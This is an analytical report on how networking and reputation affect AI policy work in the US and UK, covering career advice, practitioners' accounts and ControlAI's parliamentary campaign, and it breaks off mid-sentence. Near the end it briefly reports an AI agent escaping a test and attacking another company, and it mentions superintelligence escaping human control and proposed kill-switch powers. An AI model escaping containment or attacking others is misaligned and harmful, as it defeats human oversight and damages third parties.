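# Networking and relationship-building in AI policy careers

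## What the advice claims and why officials rely on people they trust

AI policy is the work of deciding how governments regulate, fund and use artificial intelligence. Legislators and their staff, ministers, advisers and civil servants do some of this work. Researchers and advocates outside government do much of the rest, and try to persuade these officials. Networking here means getting to know the people who make or prepare the decisions, and the people they listen to, and staying in touch with them over years. Career advisers in the field treat networking as a core skill.

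*AI policy in the US government*, a 2026 career review, makes a strong version of the claim. It was published by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches which careers do the most good and advises people on entering them. The review says political and relationship-building skills "matter as much as subject-matter expertise" because politicians don't have time to master every issue they deal with, so they rely heavily on people they trust to help them form a view. Becoming one of those people takes both knowledge and being likeable. The review acknowledges that success in Washington doesn't depend on merit alone, and suggests that people who find the culture draining consider research instead.

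The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, trains technical experts and places them in the US government and in think tanks (organisations outside government that research and propose policy), according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Horizon's *How to shape policy from outside government* gives similar advice. In it, Todd Moss, a former State Department official who now runs an energy think tank, calls networking "the channel for actually getting things accomplished".

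80,000 Hours sends its readers to Horizon's guide to networking, so the two organisations' advice is not independent. Neither has measured how much networking matters. The claim that contacts matter "as much as" expertise is a judgement, and 80,000 Hours, which labels its review a medium-depth investigation, gives no data comparing them. The judgement may well be right, but it combines several different claims.

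### What contacts are supposed to do

One claim is that contacts help a person get a job. 80,000 Hours reports that posts in the White House offices dealing with AI often go to people with long-standing relationships in government. Its longer guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, advises newcomers to consider whom they will meet in any early job, and notes that junior think-tank researchers sometimes follow a boss into a new administration. Testing the claim requires separating contacts from ability. Energetic, capable people tend to gain both acquaintances and job offers, so a survey showing that successful staffers know many people would be weak evidence that contacts helped them. A better test would compare applicants with similar records, only some of whom knew anyone in the office. Even if contacts help the candidate, they may not help the employer. Moss reads applicants' written answers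 without seeing their names or CVs, because favouring graduates of his own university was making his choices worse.

Another claim is that contacts help a proposal become policy. Moss's main example is the US Development Finance Corporation, whose blueprint he and a colleague, Ben Leo, helped draw up. They first took the idea to Senator Bob Corker, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who called it a terrible idea and told them why. They came back with answers. By the third conversation, Corker's staffer was suggesting improvements, and the proposal had changed quite a bit.

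It is hard to say what produced the result in this story. Trust grew over those conversations, but the proposal also improved, and the pair could get a committee chairman to hear them out in the first place. To establish the claim, someone would need to know what officials would have done without the relationship, and to count the failures along with the successes. Moss says the failure rate in his line of work is huge. He also says that most of his policy work consists of one- and two-page memos written for a single reader and never published, partly because he wants policymakers to see the result as their own. If that is typical, the public record misses many real successes, and outsiders have to take the word of the people who claim them.

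The remaining claim is that contacts help officials get things done inside government. On Moss's first day at the State Department, his boss, Jendayi Frazer, told him that "the enemy is right here in the building". He came to see that most of the work of foreign policy was getting American departments to agree with one another, and that anyone who entered a meeting without already knowing what the others thought had lost. 80,000 Hours makes the related argument that carrying out a policy is often a bigger bottleneck than devising one. A good test would compare officials of similar rank and authority to see whether the well-connected ones got their papers through other departments faster, but few people outside government could collect that evidence. Moss is only one official, and his field was not AI, though he is describing something he saw every day.

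One of these claims can hold without the other. A friend's recommendation can get someone a post in which she has no effect on policy, and a lobbyist who would never take a government job can rewrite a clause.

### Access and influence

Access means getting a meeting with a decision-maker, a reply from one, or a job close to one. Influence means getting the decision-maker to act differently than they otherwise would have.

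Access to officials is neither necessary nor sufficient for influencing policy. Suppose a think-tank analyst meets a senator's staffer four times about a bill on reporting AI accidents. The staffer enjoys the conversations and the senator votes for the bill, but the senator had already decided to do so before the first meeting. Meanwhile, a retired engineer who knows nobody in Washington posts a calculation showing that the bill's size threshold would exempt every company its drafters meant to cover. A committee staffer sees the post and corrects the threshold.

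Advocates can easily count their meetings with a senator, but it is harder to know what the senator would have done without them. Advocates who have to satisfy funders therefore have a strong incentive to present the number of meetings as a measure of influence. Moss has the same complaint about think tanks that point to a 75-page report when asked about their impact. He says they should be judged by who is using the report and for what.

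Influence in this sense does not necessarily do good. 80,000 Hours notes that Congress passed major opioid laws in 2016 and 2018 with broad public support, but that deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase.

### Why an official judges the source

The argument for relying on trusted people starts with officials' workload. Legislators have to take positions on everything from farm subsidies to submarines with only a small office to help. Leticia García Martínez, who briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians for the advocacy group ControlAI, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that MPs typically have three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and that members of the House of Lords often have fewer or none. IPSA, the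 public body that funds MPs' offices, says in *Staffing* that it calculates the budget to cover five full-time posts.

Some offices are bigger. Richard Lloyd, chair of the Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority (IPSA), told MPs at a March hearing that some of them now employ ten or more people (Speaker's Committee for the Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority, *IPSA's Main Estimate and Business Plan 2026-27*, 2026). But the new money he described was mostly for paying existing staff, especially caseworkers, and for clearing backlogs, so an MP can hire several more people and still have nobody who reads about AI.

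In Washington, the difficulty is more that the staffers who handle AI in House members' offices also cover other subjects. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, reported in October that no House member appeared to employ a staffer who worked only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first. The count covers only people whom members recruit directly to their own offices, so it excludes specialists on committee staffs and fellows whom outside organizations such as Horizon place in Congress.

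Many of these staffers also say they feel overwhelmed by the demands of the job, including 81% of the 138 senior congressional staffers surveyed in *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024). Only 5% of those invited took part, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

Officials also have difficulty checking technical claims themselves. A staffer cannot find out in an afternoon whether an AI model can hide its aims from its developers. García Martínez puts the share of parliamentarians who were only somewhat familiar with AI at 80 to 85%, and most of those had done little more than try ChatGPT on simple tasks. In the US, Senate offices may use chatbots, but *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September that they are not authorised to use the more advanced tools that the debate over regulation is about.

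Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in 1995. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) calls for rebuilding it and points out that six of the largest technology companies together now employ more than 350 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. Moran describes a legislature with almost nobody reliable to ask, which is probably too bleak. In Goldschmidt's survey, the share of staffers who were very satisfied with the nonpartisan expertise available inside the legislative branch rose by 20 points in a year.

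An official who cannot check a claim can still consider whether the person making it has been right before, has something to sell, and mentions the arguments against her own side. He already knows this about someone he has dealt with for years, and that person would lose a valuable relationship by misleading him. A stranger has no record with him and little to lose. This is a sensible reason to prefer familiar sources, and it would hold even if nobody in Washington enjoyed socializing.

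The argument from limited time supports having a good reputation more firmly than knowing people, because officials can trust someone without knowing them personally. García Martínez found that if she simply told a parliamentarian that AI posed a risk of extinction, she had to defend the claim alone, as a stranger without much standing. So she opened with a 2023 statement to that effect and handed over the list of signatories, which included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies. This let her borrow their credibility in a first meeting. A well-regarded employer or a relevant doctorate can also provide some credibility.

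Knowing officials also lets an outsider learn from them. Staffers know which objections would kill a proposal, but they will tell an outsider only if they expect discretion. Moss tries ideas on officials in private long before he publishes, and warns that an outsider who is too public about a relationship can lose it for good. He also learned in government what officials can absorb. His think tank's standard product had been a statistical paper full of regression tables, but at the State Department he never saw one and relied on summaries of a page or less. Someone who knows an official can write a summary that short on the question the official is worrying about that month.

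All of this works equally well for people with bad advice. A company lobbyist can be punctual, pleasant and accurate on every small point for ten years and still leave out the most important one. One Senate legislative director told Goldschmidt that overloaded offices turn to private-sector bodies "with conflicted interests" for help.

### Who decides what in the two capitals

A contact's value depends on what that person can decide. Members of Congress vote, but much of the substance comes from staff. Personal staff work for one member and cover many subjects. Committee staff specialise, brief the committee's members and do more of the drafting. Committees can amend a bill or let it die, and the majority party chooses their chairs and sets the agenda. *The US AI policy landscape* offers the rule of thumb that a job usually has more influence in the Senate than in the House, on a committee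 than in one member's office, and with the majority party than with the minority.

Federal agencies turn laws into working rules. The Commerce Department, for instance, contains the bureau that controls exports of advanced chips and the institute that sets technical standards. The president's team selects political appointees, who set an agency's direction and usually leave with the president. Civil servants carry out that direction and stay on after the appointees leave. The White House cannot pass laws, but its offices steer the agencies and can act within days.

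Power is more concentrated in Westminster than in Washington. Ministers decide policy and introduce most of the bills that become law. Special advisers, who are political appointees, counsel ministers and lose their posts when their minister leaves. A politically neutral civil service prepares options for ministers and carries out their decisions. Backbenchers, the MPs who hold no ministerial or opposition front-bench post, can ask questions, sit on select committees and propose amendments, but they seldom defeat a government that has a secure majority. Peers, the members of the House of Lords, revise bills and can delay them. An advocate who wins over a backbencher or a peer therefore has less influence on a decision than one who wins over the right committee staffer in Washington.

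### Why timing favours relationships made earlier

A policy window is a short period in which policy change becomes possible, often after a crisis. Within twelve days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush signed an order freezing the assets of terrorist groups. About six weeks after the attacks, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly widened government surveillance.

At that speed, the pressures that make officials rely on familiar sources get worse. They need a workable text within days and have no time to assess a new adviser, so they call people whose judgement they already know. That trust takes months or years to build, so the work has to start before the crisis. The 80,000 Hours guide gives the example of COVID-19, which turned long-time biosecurity specialists into sought-after advisers almost overnight, and concludes that people should acquire expertise and connections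 before an issue becomes prominent. For AI, it adds that anyone who expects the decisive choices within three to five years should specialise sooner than a newcomer to policy normally would.

The COVID example is weaker evidence for networking than it seems, because those specialists had spent years learning the subject as well as meeting people, and either could explain the phone calls. The example also comes from a field that got its chance to influence policy. Many people must have built contacts for a chance that never came, and career guides do not profile them.

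80,000 Hours itself warns that the people who matter most for AI policy this year may not be the same people next year, as officials retire and administrations change. Moss deals with this by staying in touch with people wherever they go. Some of them were congressional interns when he first knew them. He swapped jokes and news with them for ten years, and they now hold very influential posts.

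## What practitioners report about building relationships in Washington and Westminster

Most of what outsiders know about how policy people build relationships comes from those who have done it. Career advisers in Washington, a former State Department official and a think-tanker who spent a year in a British ministry have all described their methods in some detail. They agree on much of the practice but disagree about how much expertise a newcomer needs before starting to network. Some of their advice to job-seekers would not suit someone seeking support for a proposal.

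### Getting a first job

Newcomers to Washington usually begin with informational interviews, or coffee chats: short conversations about someone's work in which they don't ask for a job. 80,000 Hours reports that it is not unusual to have 20 to 30 of these when trying to enter a new area of work in the city or work out which role would suit you. In the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Launchpad* (2026), Jarom Gordon, a Horizon employee and recent congressional intern, describes giving an intern advice as a 20-minute task. At that length, thirty chats would take ten hours plus preparation, far less time than a master's degree. Neither source reports how many people had thirty chats and still didn't find a job.

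Gordon suggests that interns start with the people in their own office. The communications director may have a friend at a relevant think tank, and the legislative director may know that an allied office is about to hire. After that, he suggests alumni of the same university, people from the same state and people who work on the same issue. He particularly recommends those who now hold the jobs an intern might want in two or three years. Zershaaneh, who collected tips from 80,000 Hours' career advisers, reports the same preference for people one or two steps ahead, partly because they are easier to get a meeting with. Gordon thinks big receptions are useful mainly for arranging one-to-one conversations later. His chart gives a well-chosen coffee a 0.8% chance of leading to a job and a chat at a reception a 0.06% chance, but his editors point out that the numbers are a joke, and he offers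 no real ones.

The advisers say a meeting request should be brief and explain why the writer chose that person. Before the meeting, Gordon suggests that newcomers look up whatever is already online, write down a few questions and practise a short account of their background and goals. A contact can more easily pass on an opening after hearing "press assistant roles" than after hearing only "policy". Both Gordon and the advisers suggest asking at the end who else to talk to, and the advisers suggest asking even if the person declines to meet. If there is no reply, the advisers recommend following up only once.

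Newcomers can also help others. The advisers suggest looking for peers who want reading recommendations, heads of organisations who need job candidates, and people at an earlier stage who could use guidance.

A meeting with an official about policy takes more preparation. *Effectively Communicating with DC Policymakers* recommends writing a memo before asking for the meeting, having someone with government experience check it, and sending it with the request. It also recommends following up with a thank-you note and anything the official showed interest in. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told Horizon that technical experts can lose the credibility they have earned in public by seeming not to take a staffer's job or time seriously. He suggests that first-timers get advice from someone who knows what a good meeting looks like.

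The networking guide in the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Policy Career Guides* (2025) describes networking as a learnable skill that can bring advice, news of vacancies, stronger applications and more impact once in the job. The companion guide to Congress advises readers to talk to people adjacent to Congress before they approach current staffers. For federal agencies, Horizon advises readers to first list possible offices, then research their people and current work, talk to someone there, and finally draw up a plan.

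One weakness of this method is that people tend to recommend others like themselves. A chain of introductions that starts with an AI safety group can run through thirty meetings without reaching anyone who thinks AI safety is a distraction. The advisers suggest visiting cities where many people are interested in existential risks and effective altruism (a movement devoted to doing the most good), which makes this more likely. This may not matter to someone looking for a job in the same circle, but someone who wants to pass a bill needs to hear from the people who will oppose it.

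First jobs are partly a way of meeting people too. 80,000 Hours rates junior think-tank posts highly because they let someone publish and build a Washington network at the same time, and says that time in government provides contacts that are hard to get any other way. People commonly get into committee work by starting in a member's personal office and moving once they have the experience and the network. However, turnover is high enough that 80,000 Hours lists having to rebuild relationships with new colleagues and bosses among the causes of burnout.

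### Horizon's fellowship as a way in

A fellowship can supply many of these introductions at once. The Horizon fellowship lasts up to two years, or six months for junior fellows, and has separate tracks for the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, applicants don't need policy experience, but competitive ones can generally show that they know their technology. *Doing Big Things in Policy*, a podcast episode by Schneider and Chow (2026), describes the selection criteria as ambition and humility. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy* lists past hosts including the Defense and Commerce Departments, the White House, Senate committees and individual House members' offices.

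Opportunity Desk, a site that advertises such programmes, sets out the 2026 timetable. From January to March, fellows trained part-time and remotely while keeping their jobs. They studied how the federal government works and the main debates on AI and biosecurity, and practised writing memos. The training ended with a weekend in Washington, where they met dozens of specialists. In April and May, Horizon introduced each fellow to possible hosts, and most received several offers. The next cohort will train on the same schedule and start work in summer 2027, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Fellows still have to persuade a host to take them, but they don't have to find one through their own networking.

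In a recruitment advert, *Senior Program Associate*, Horizon reports that it has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, with 35 more in 2026, and that its placement rate is 100%. It also says that "a large majority" of alumni stay in policy and public service. The placement rate is less surprising than it would be for ordinary job applicants, because Horizon funds the placements and chooses the candidates. High retention is also unsurprising, since people who give up a technical career for a policy fellowship presumably want to work in policy, and it doesn't show whether they influence decisions.

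### How Todd Moss moves a proposal

People who already have a job and a proposal use contacts differently, to improve the proposal and win support for it. In his interview with Horizon's Remco Zwetsloot, Todd Moss describes starting with a problem that officials can't solve and can't talk about openly. He works on it from outside, then takes them a rough idea and asks what they think. They usually tell him it will never work and give a couple of reasons. He deals with those and comes back. After a few rounds, a sceptic often becomes curious, and then an ally. He judges whether a project is worth continuing mainly by whether this is happening.

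At the first meeting, Senator Bob Corker rejected the plan for the US Development Finance Corporation, which finances private projects in poorer countries. Moss and his colleague Ben Leo kept answering Corker's objections and revising the plan, and by the third conversation Corker's staffer was helping to improve it. In 2018 Corker introduced the Senate bill that created the agency.

By the time Corker changed his mind, Moss and Leo had better answers and a different plan. They had had access to him from the start, so access can't explain the change. The relationship helped by keeping the conversation going after a flat refusal and by letting Corker's office say privately what was wrong. Moss thinks this had to happen in private. He argues that outsiders are free to think big, but insiders are much better judges of what is feasible.

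Moss and Leo influenced Corker's office, and the office also changed what they were proposing. Moss doesn't say what the objections were or what the pair gave up to meet them. The final version may have been better policy, or only easier to pass. Congress also had its own reason to act by 2018, because many members were worried about Chinese lending abroad.

Moss's policy work consists mostly of short private memos, which suit officials who have no time. He doesn't discuss the risk of mistakes going uncorrected. That has a good chance of happening with a private memo because its one reader is overworked and, unlike with a published report, no one who knows the subject better has the chance to rebut it.

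Before meetings between agencies, Moss gets to know his counterparts individually, preferably over lunch, and finds out what they object to and what their bosses want from them. Otherwise, he imagines, a scientist could be thrown into a room of 25 people, 20 of them strangers, after everyone else has negotiated. Moss also trades news. An outsider who talks to several agencies often hears about a plan in one of them before officials in the others do, and quietly warning them earns goodwill and information in return. He admits that this sounds "a little like horse trading". Unlike the Corker conversations, these exchanges don't test a proposal.

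In a comment under the interview, a patient campaigning for research into ME and long Covid objected that private persuasion achieves little without public pressure. They credited nationwide protests in Germany with helping to win a research programme worth €50 million a year. The objection matters less in Moss's example, because few voters had a view on how the government should organise development finance. But being trusted may not be enough for someone advocating AI regulation that large companies oppose.

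Moss and Chilson differ on how much a newcomer needs to know. Moss thinks newcomers need a grounding in the subject and some knowledge of how things have happened before, but that those who arrive believing they are the world's expert are unlikely to change policy. He works on nuclear power but says he knows nothing about nuclear engineering. He relies on calling people who do. Chilson advises people entering AI policy to go deep on one topic early, since plenty of others have broad opinions. Moss's approach works only because some of his contacts have the kind of deep knowledge Chilson recommends.

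### A year inside Whitehall

In *Accurate Maps, Wrong Country*, Tom Westgarth describes a year at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where he helped carry out the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan while on secondment (a temporary transfer) from a think tank. He had assumed that government was short of good ideas, but found that it had more than it could use and that most never got as far as being announced.

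He blames this partly on the number of people who can say no. A project costing more than about £5 million may need approval from directors in several teams, a director general, special advisers, the minister, the permanent secretary (the department's top civil servant), an investment committee, other departments, the Treasury and Number 10. An outside advocate who has persuaded the minister may therefore still need to persuade the others. When ministers asked other bodies how they would support the plan, one agency responded to each of the fifty recommendations with some version of "we will continue our existing programme". In another case, though, a British startup received support despite lawyers' concerns because a minister formally accepted responsibility.

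Timing helped more than argument in one of Westgarth's successes. The department badly wanted things to announce at London Tech Week, a large annual conference, and his team used this to push through the Encode AI for Science Fellowship. Westgarth notes that Henry de Zoete, who advised Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on AI, recommends the same tactic. Ministers need something to announce at these events, and an advocate who knows the date can have a proposal ready.

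Getting approval for OpenBind was harder. The project brought together the national synchrotron, academic laboratories and companies to produce data on how drug-like molecules bind to proteins. Legal and commercial teams spent months asking why the government was awarding the money directly instead of holding a competition. The project gained real momentum only when Nobel laureate David Baker and drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs endorsed it in writing and committed to joining. Their standing mattered more in this case than anyone's friendship with an official, although both were endorsing a project they would take part in.

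Westgarth says that one WhatsApp message from the right special adviser to the right minister could do what six months of formal process could not. He recommends doing this sparingly. Colleagues may see it as disloyal, and he admits that he sometimes overstepped and thinks he took more risks than a permanent official would because he was leaving soon. Bypassing review also means missing any useful criticism, and he says some of the scrutiny OpenBind went through improved how its backers ran it.

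In ordinary work, he found the best results in small teams of very capable officials. Senior civil servants had so little time that they spent at most thirty seconds skimming an email he had taken thirty minutes to write. He advises putting the request in bold at the top, which is close to what Moss learned at the State Department. He also advises newcomers to find good colleagues themselves rather than wait for a line manager to introduce them, to ask those colleagues who else is good, and to build trust quickly.

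Westgarth regrets not bringing in more people from outside, and urges officials to introduce talented acquaintances to those who control hiring. He argues that good people bring in more good people. But they may also bring in people who resemble them, so Moss hides applicants' names and universities from himself.

Paul Ovenden, a former aide to Keir Starmer in Number 10, is less welcoming to outsiders. Westgarth cites his idea of a "Stakeholder State", in which interest groups and public bodies take up the time of the people at the centre of government. Westgarth thinks the problem goes deeper, but Ovenden's complaint is relevant to networking because every coffee meeting also takes up an official's time.

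British advice to academics is to build trust first. Dewi Knight, director of the research centre PolicyWISE, told an event in Cardiff that researchers should build a profile and a network, then persuade, then set out the bigger picture. His advice is reported in *The role of networking and relationships in your policy engagement journey*, from UPEN, a network of universities that work with policymakers. Moss and Leo worked in nearly the opposite order, winning Corker over by answering his objections. At UPEN's Belfast event, Ann Watt of the think tank Pivotal said that conversations could still happen even though Northern Ireland had no functioning government at the time.

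### Where British practice differs

Party affiliation matters much earlier in an American career than in a British one. 80,000 Hours warns that a past donation can effectively tie someone to one party for many posts, and suggests campaign work as a way into a congressional office. A British secondee like Westgarth joins a politically neutral civil service and doesn't have to choose a party, though a special adviser does.

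Hiring also works differently. Each member of Congress recruits separately, so it helps to know people in many offices. The British civil service generally has to recruit through open competition, so personal recommendations have less influence. Secondments are one way around this. Moss adds that the United States is unusual in giving influential jobs to people in their twenties. He was a deputy assistant secretary at 37, about 30 years younger than most of his African counterparts.

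Outsiders also get decisions made differently in the two capitals. Moss could take a plan to one committee chairman and work on it with his staff. Westgarth had to get his plan past a series of people, any of whom could stall it, so he needed allies in several places and a reason for them all to act at once. But he is one secondee in one department, and he warns that other parts of Whitehall may work differently.

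### Whose experience gets recorded

These accounts come almost entirely from people for whom networking worked. Gordon reports that he has never met anyone who minded talking to interns, but he would be unlikely to meet such people because they don't answer interns' emails. A former intern who had thirty coffee meetings, ran out of savings and went home is also unlikely to write a guide. Without knowing how many interns had that experience, nobody can say whether that many meetings improve the odds of getting a job.

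Advisers may also recommend whatever suited them. Someone who enjoys happy hours will remember the useful ones, and Moss, who says never to waste a meal, has spent a career in work that rewards sociability. Someone who got the same results by writing careful comments on draft regulations would give different advice, and might be less willing to give interviews.

Several of these sources also have something to promote. Horizon publishes the networking guide, conducts the interviews and runs the fellowship. It also runs a nine-month Career Accelerator that includes mentoring and training in networking, according to the La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026). 80,000 Hours offers free career advice and introductions. Chilson praised Horizon in an interview that also advertised his appearance at a Horizon workshop. These organisations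 have an incentive to conclude that newcomers need a network and help building it. That doesn't make their advice wrong, and organisations that have helped hundreds of people into policy jobs have seen more cases than anyone else.

Admissions that go against a speaker's interest therefore deserve more weight than success stories. Moss compares his work to venture capital, where most bets fail, and Westgarth describes many good proposals that failed despite the able people working on them. Horizon could provide better evidence by following the applicants it narrowly rejected as well as those it narrowly accepted. If the two groups had similar careers five years later, the fellowship would mostly be picking people who were going to succeed anyway.

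## What outreach records and lobbying studies show

Advocates who start without contacts can help show how much contacts matter. ControlAI, the group for which García Martínez briefed parliamentarians, says it had no parliamentary contacts when it started in Westminster in December 2024. It campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities and could escape human control. Most of the figures on its progress come from ControlAI or its allies. Economists and political scientists have stronger evidence about lobbyists in the United States, though none of it concerns AI.

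### ControlAI's method and record

García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians who had already shown an interest in AI. This was slow and reached few people, so she also wrote to others, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. Two advisers usually led the briefing, which lasted about 45 minutes and ended with a request to support the campaign publicly. She then tried to ask which colleagues might be interested, and asked for introductions to any she couldn't reach herself.

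She also followed up relentlessly, and reports that nobody got angry and some people thanked her. 80,000 Hours' advisers tell job-seekers to follow up only once. Both approaches may be right, because a job-seeker is asking for a favour, while an MP's office expects campaigners to write and easily loses track of their emails.

The statement that supporters sign cites experts' warnings about extinction, says superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. One in three of the 70-odd lawmakers whom García Martínez had briefed by mid-May 2025 signed it, though people had told ControlAI at the outset that lawmakers would never sign anything so strong. She trusts signatures more than compliments, because parliamentarians are too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time.

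The total passed 100 in December 2025, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. It reached 125 by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, according to an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author. At the end of July, Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) still put it at "more than 125". Sign-ups therefore seem to have slowed after the first year. This may be because the most receptive lawmakers signed first, but ControlAI was also starting to work on legislation and in other countries.

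Meanwhile, the success rate of briefings rose. By March 2026, about one in two UK lawmakers signed after a briefing, according to Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI. lgonza puts the rate at 48.5%, counting only people who didn't support the campaign before the meeting. Neither explains the rise from one in three. The advisers may have become better at briefing, or lawmakers may have found it easier to sign once a hundred colleagues had.

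Briefings probably don't account for all the signatures. If the 160 meetings were with 160 different lawmakers, none of them already supporters, a rate of 48.5% would produce about 78 signatures. Almost 50 people would then have signed some other way, such as in reply to an email. The evaluation attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents.

Nobody has published how many lawmakers ignored ControlAI or turned it down. Lawmakers who spend 45 minutes hearing about AI are presumably more open to persuasion than their colleagues, so the one-in-two rate would not hold for Parliament as a whole. ControlAI says it started with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers, and the evaluation estimates that 8.9% of them have signed.

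Still, strangers with no money to offer got well over a hundred meetings. They had some help, because they could show lawmakers a list of eminent scientists who shared their worry and a YouGov poll in which 79% of the British public supported creating an AI regulator. In about nine months in the US, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as staff in more than 90 congressional offices. People don't need prior contacts to meet ordinary legislators. Ministers may be harder to reach, since the evaluation found only about one documented ministerial meeting for ControlAI.

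### How the campaign compares with others

The same evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and calls it one of the fastest and most resource-efficient. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. The authors disclose this and publish enough figures for readers to check the efficiency claim.

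A simple check is to divide each campaign's signatures by the number of months it ran and the number of staff who worked on Parliament. ControlAI's 125 signatures over 16 months, with about three advisers, come to 2.6 per staff-month. The table shows the same calculation for three of the other campaigns, using the evaluation's figures.

| Campaign | Signatures | Months | Parliamentary staff | Per month | Per staff-month |
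|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all UK legislatures | 125 | 16 | about 3 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 | about 3 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 66 | 1–2 | 3.7 | 1.9–3.7 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 | 3–5 | 7.3 | 1.5–2.4 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 42 | 10–20 | 9.8 | 0.5–1.0 |

Zero Hour, a small campaign for a Climate and Nature Bill, is probably the campaign most similar to ControlAI's. ControlAI recruited supporters about twice as fast, but it was not clearly more efficient per adviser. Zero Hour's supporters are all MPs and peers, whereas 32 of ControlAI's sit in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Without those 32, ControlAI's efficiency per adviser falls to the bottom of Zero Hour's range. Excluding them slightly understates ControlAI's efficiency, since its advisers spent some of their time recruiting them.

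The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up Westminster politicians slightly faster than ControlAI. It had contacts ControlAI lacked. A wealthy Labour donor chaired it, a former member of Labour's National Executive Committee ran it, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. The public also supported its cause, so contacts may not explain even this small advantage.

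The staffing figures are rough, and some of the factors they omit would make ControlAI compare better. Zero Hour had more than 75,000 registered supporters, whose unpaid work doesn't appear in the table. Its issue was also already familiar, while ControlAI often had to explain what superintelligence was before asking anyone to oppose it.

The evaluation's rating of ControlAI's request as demanding is debatable. The statement asks the government to deliver "on its promise" to regulate, so a Labour MP could sign it without opposing party policy. García Martínez told a reader that she reminded both Labour and Conservative politicians of that promise.

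The Big Ask, run by Friends of the Earth, looks inefficient when measured by signatures per adviser. It had at least three times as many parliamentary staff as ControlAI, and its 412 MPs had only signed a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little. But the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and Parliament passed it in 2008. The measure would still rank The Big Ask below the People's Pledge, which waited years for its referendum, and two campaigns that were still collecting names.

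### What happened to ControlAI's proposals

Some of ControlAI's supporters have done more than sign. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled amendment NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the group worked with him on it. The amendment would have let the Secretary of State order a data centre or an AI system to shut down in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk, and would have required regular reports on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists 11 co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and an independent.

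When the Commons debated the bill on 16 June, Sobel said he would not push NC12 to a vote (Hansard, 2026). The minister replied that the bill already let the Secretary of State direct regulated organisations when a compromise of their systems threatened national security, and that such a direction could include isolating an AI model. MPs voted on three other amendments and rejected them all, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The bill then passed its third reading without NC12.

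In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords, as ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports. The government rejected the idea, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

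On 19 October, however, the government tabled its own AI amendment to the same bill. The amendment is meant to help find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of a "power to stop" among the gaps in British AI law. One of the committee's 11 members, Chris Bloore, had co-sponsored NC12.

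ControlAI may have contributed to this shift, but there was another obvious cause. Ahmed reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that an AI agent had escaped from a test and attacked another company. Ministers might well have wanted more power to investigate such incidents even if they had never heard of ControlAI.

On 8 September, Sobel also introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, which adds that backbench bills very rarely become law. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, urged the prime minister to support it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). One signatory, Lord Goldsmith, also asked what the government was discussing with other countries. A minister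 replied by restating the existing policy of regulating most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

ControlAI has probably influenced some legislators. Sobel is unlikely to have introduced that bill without the group that wrote it, and asking for a ban commits a lawmaker to more than signing a general statement does. But ministers have refused both of ControlAI's requests.

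ControlAI could have measured its effect on legislators more directly with little extra effort. Because it planned to approach all of them anyway, it could have done so in random order, then compared the speeches and votes of legislators it had already briefed with those of legislators it had not yet reached.

### What clients pay lobbyists for

American lobbyists have to report their clients and income, so economists can estimate what a lobbyist's contacts are worth to clients. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen used reports from 1998 to 2008 to follow about 1,100 former congressional staffers who had become lobbyists. They looked at what happened when a lobbyist's old boss left Congress.

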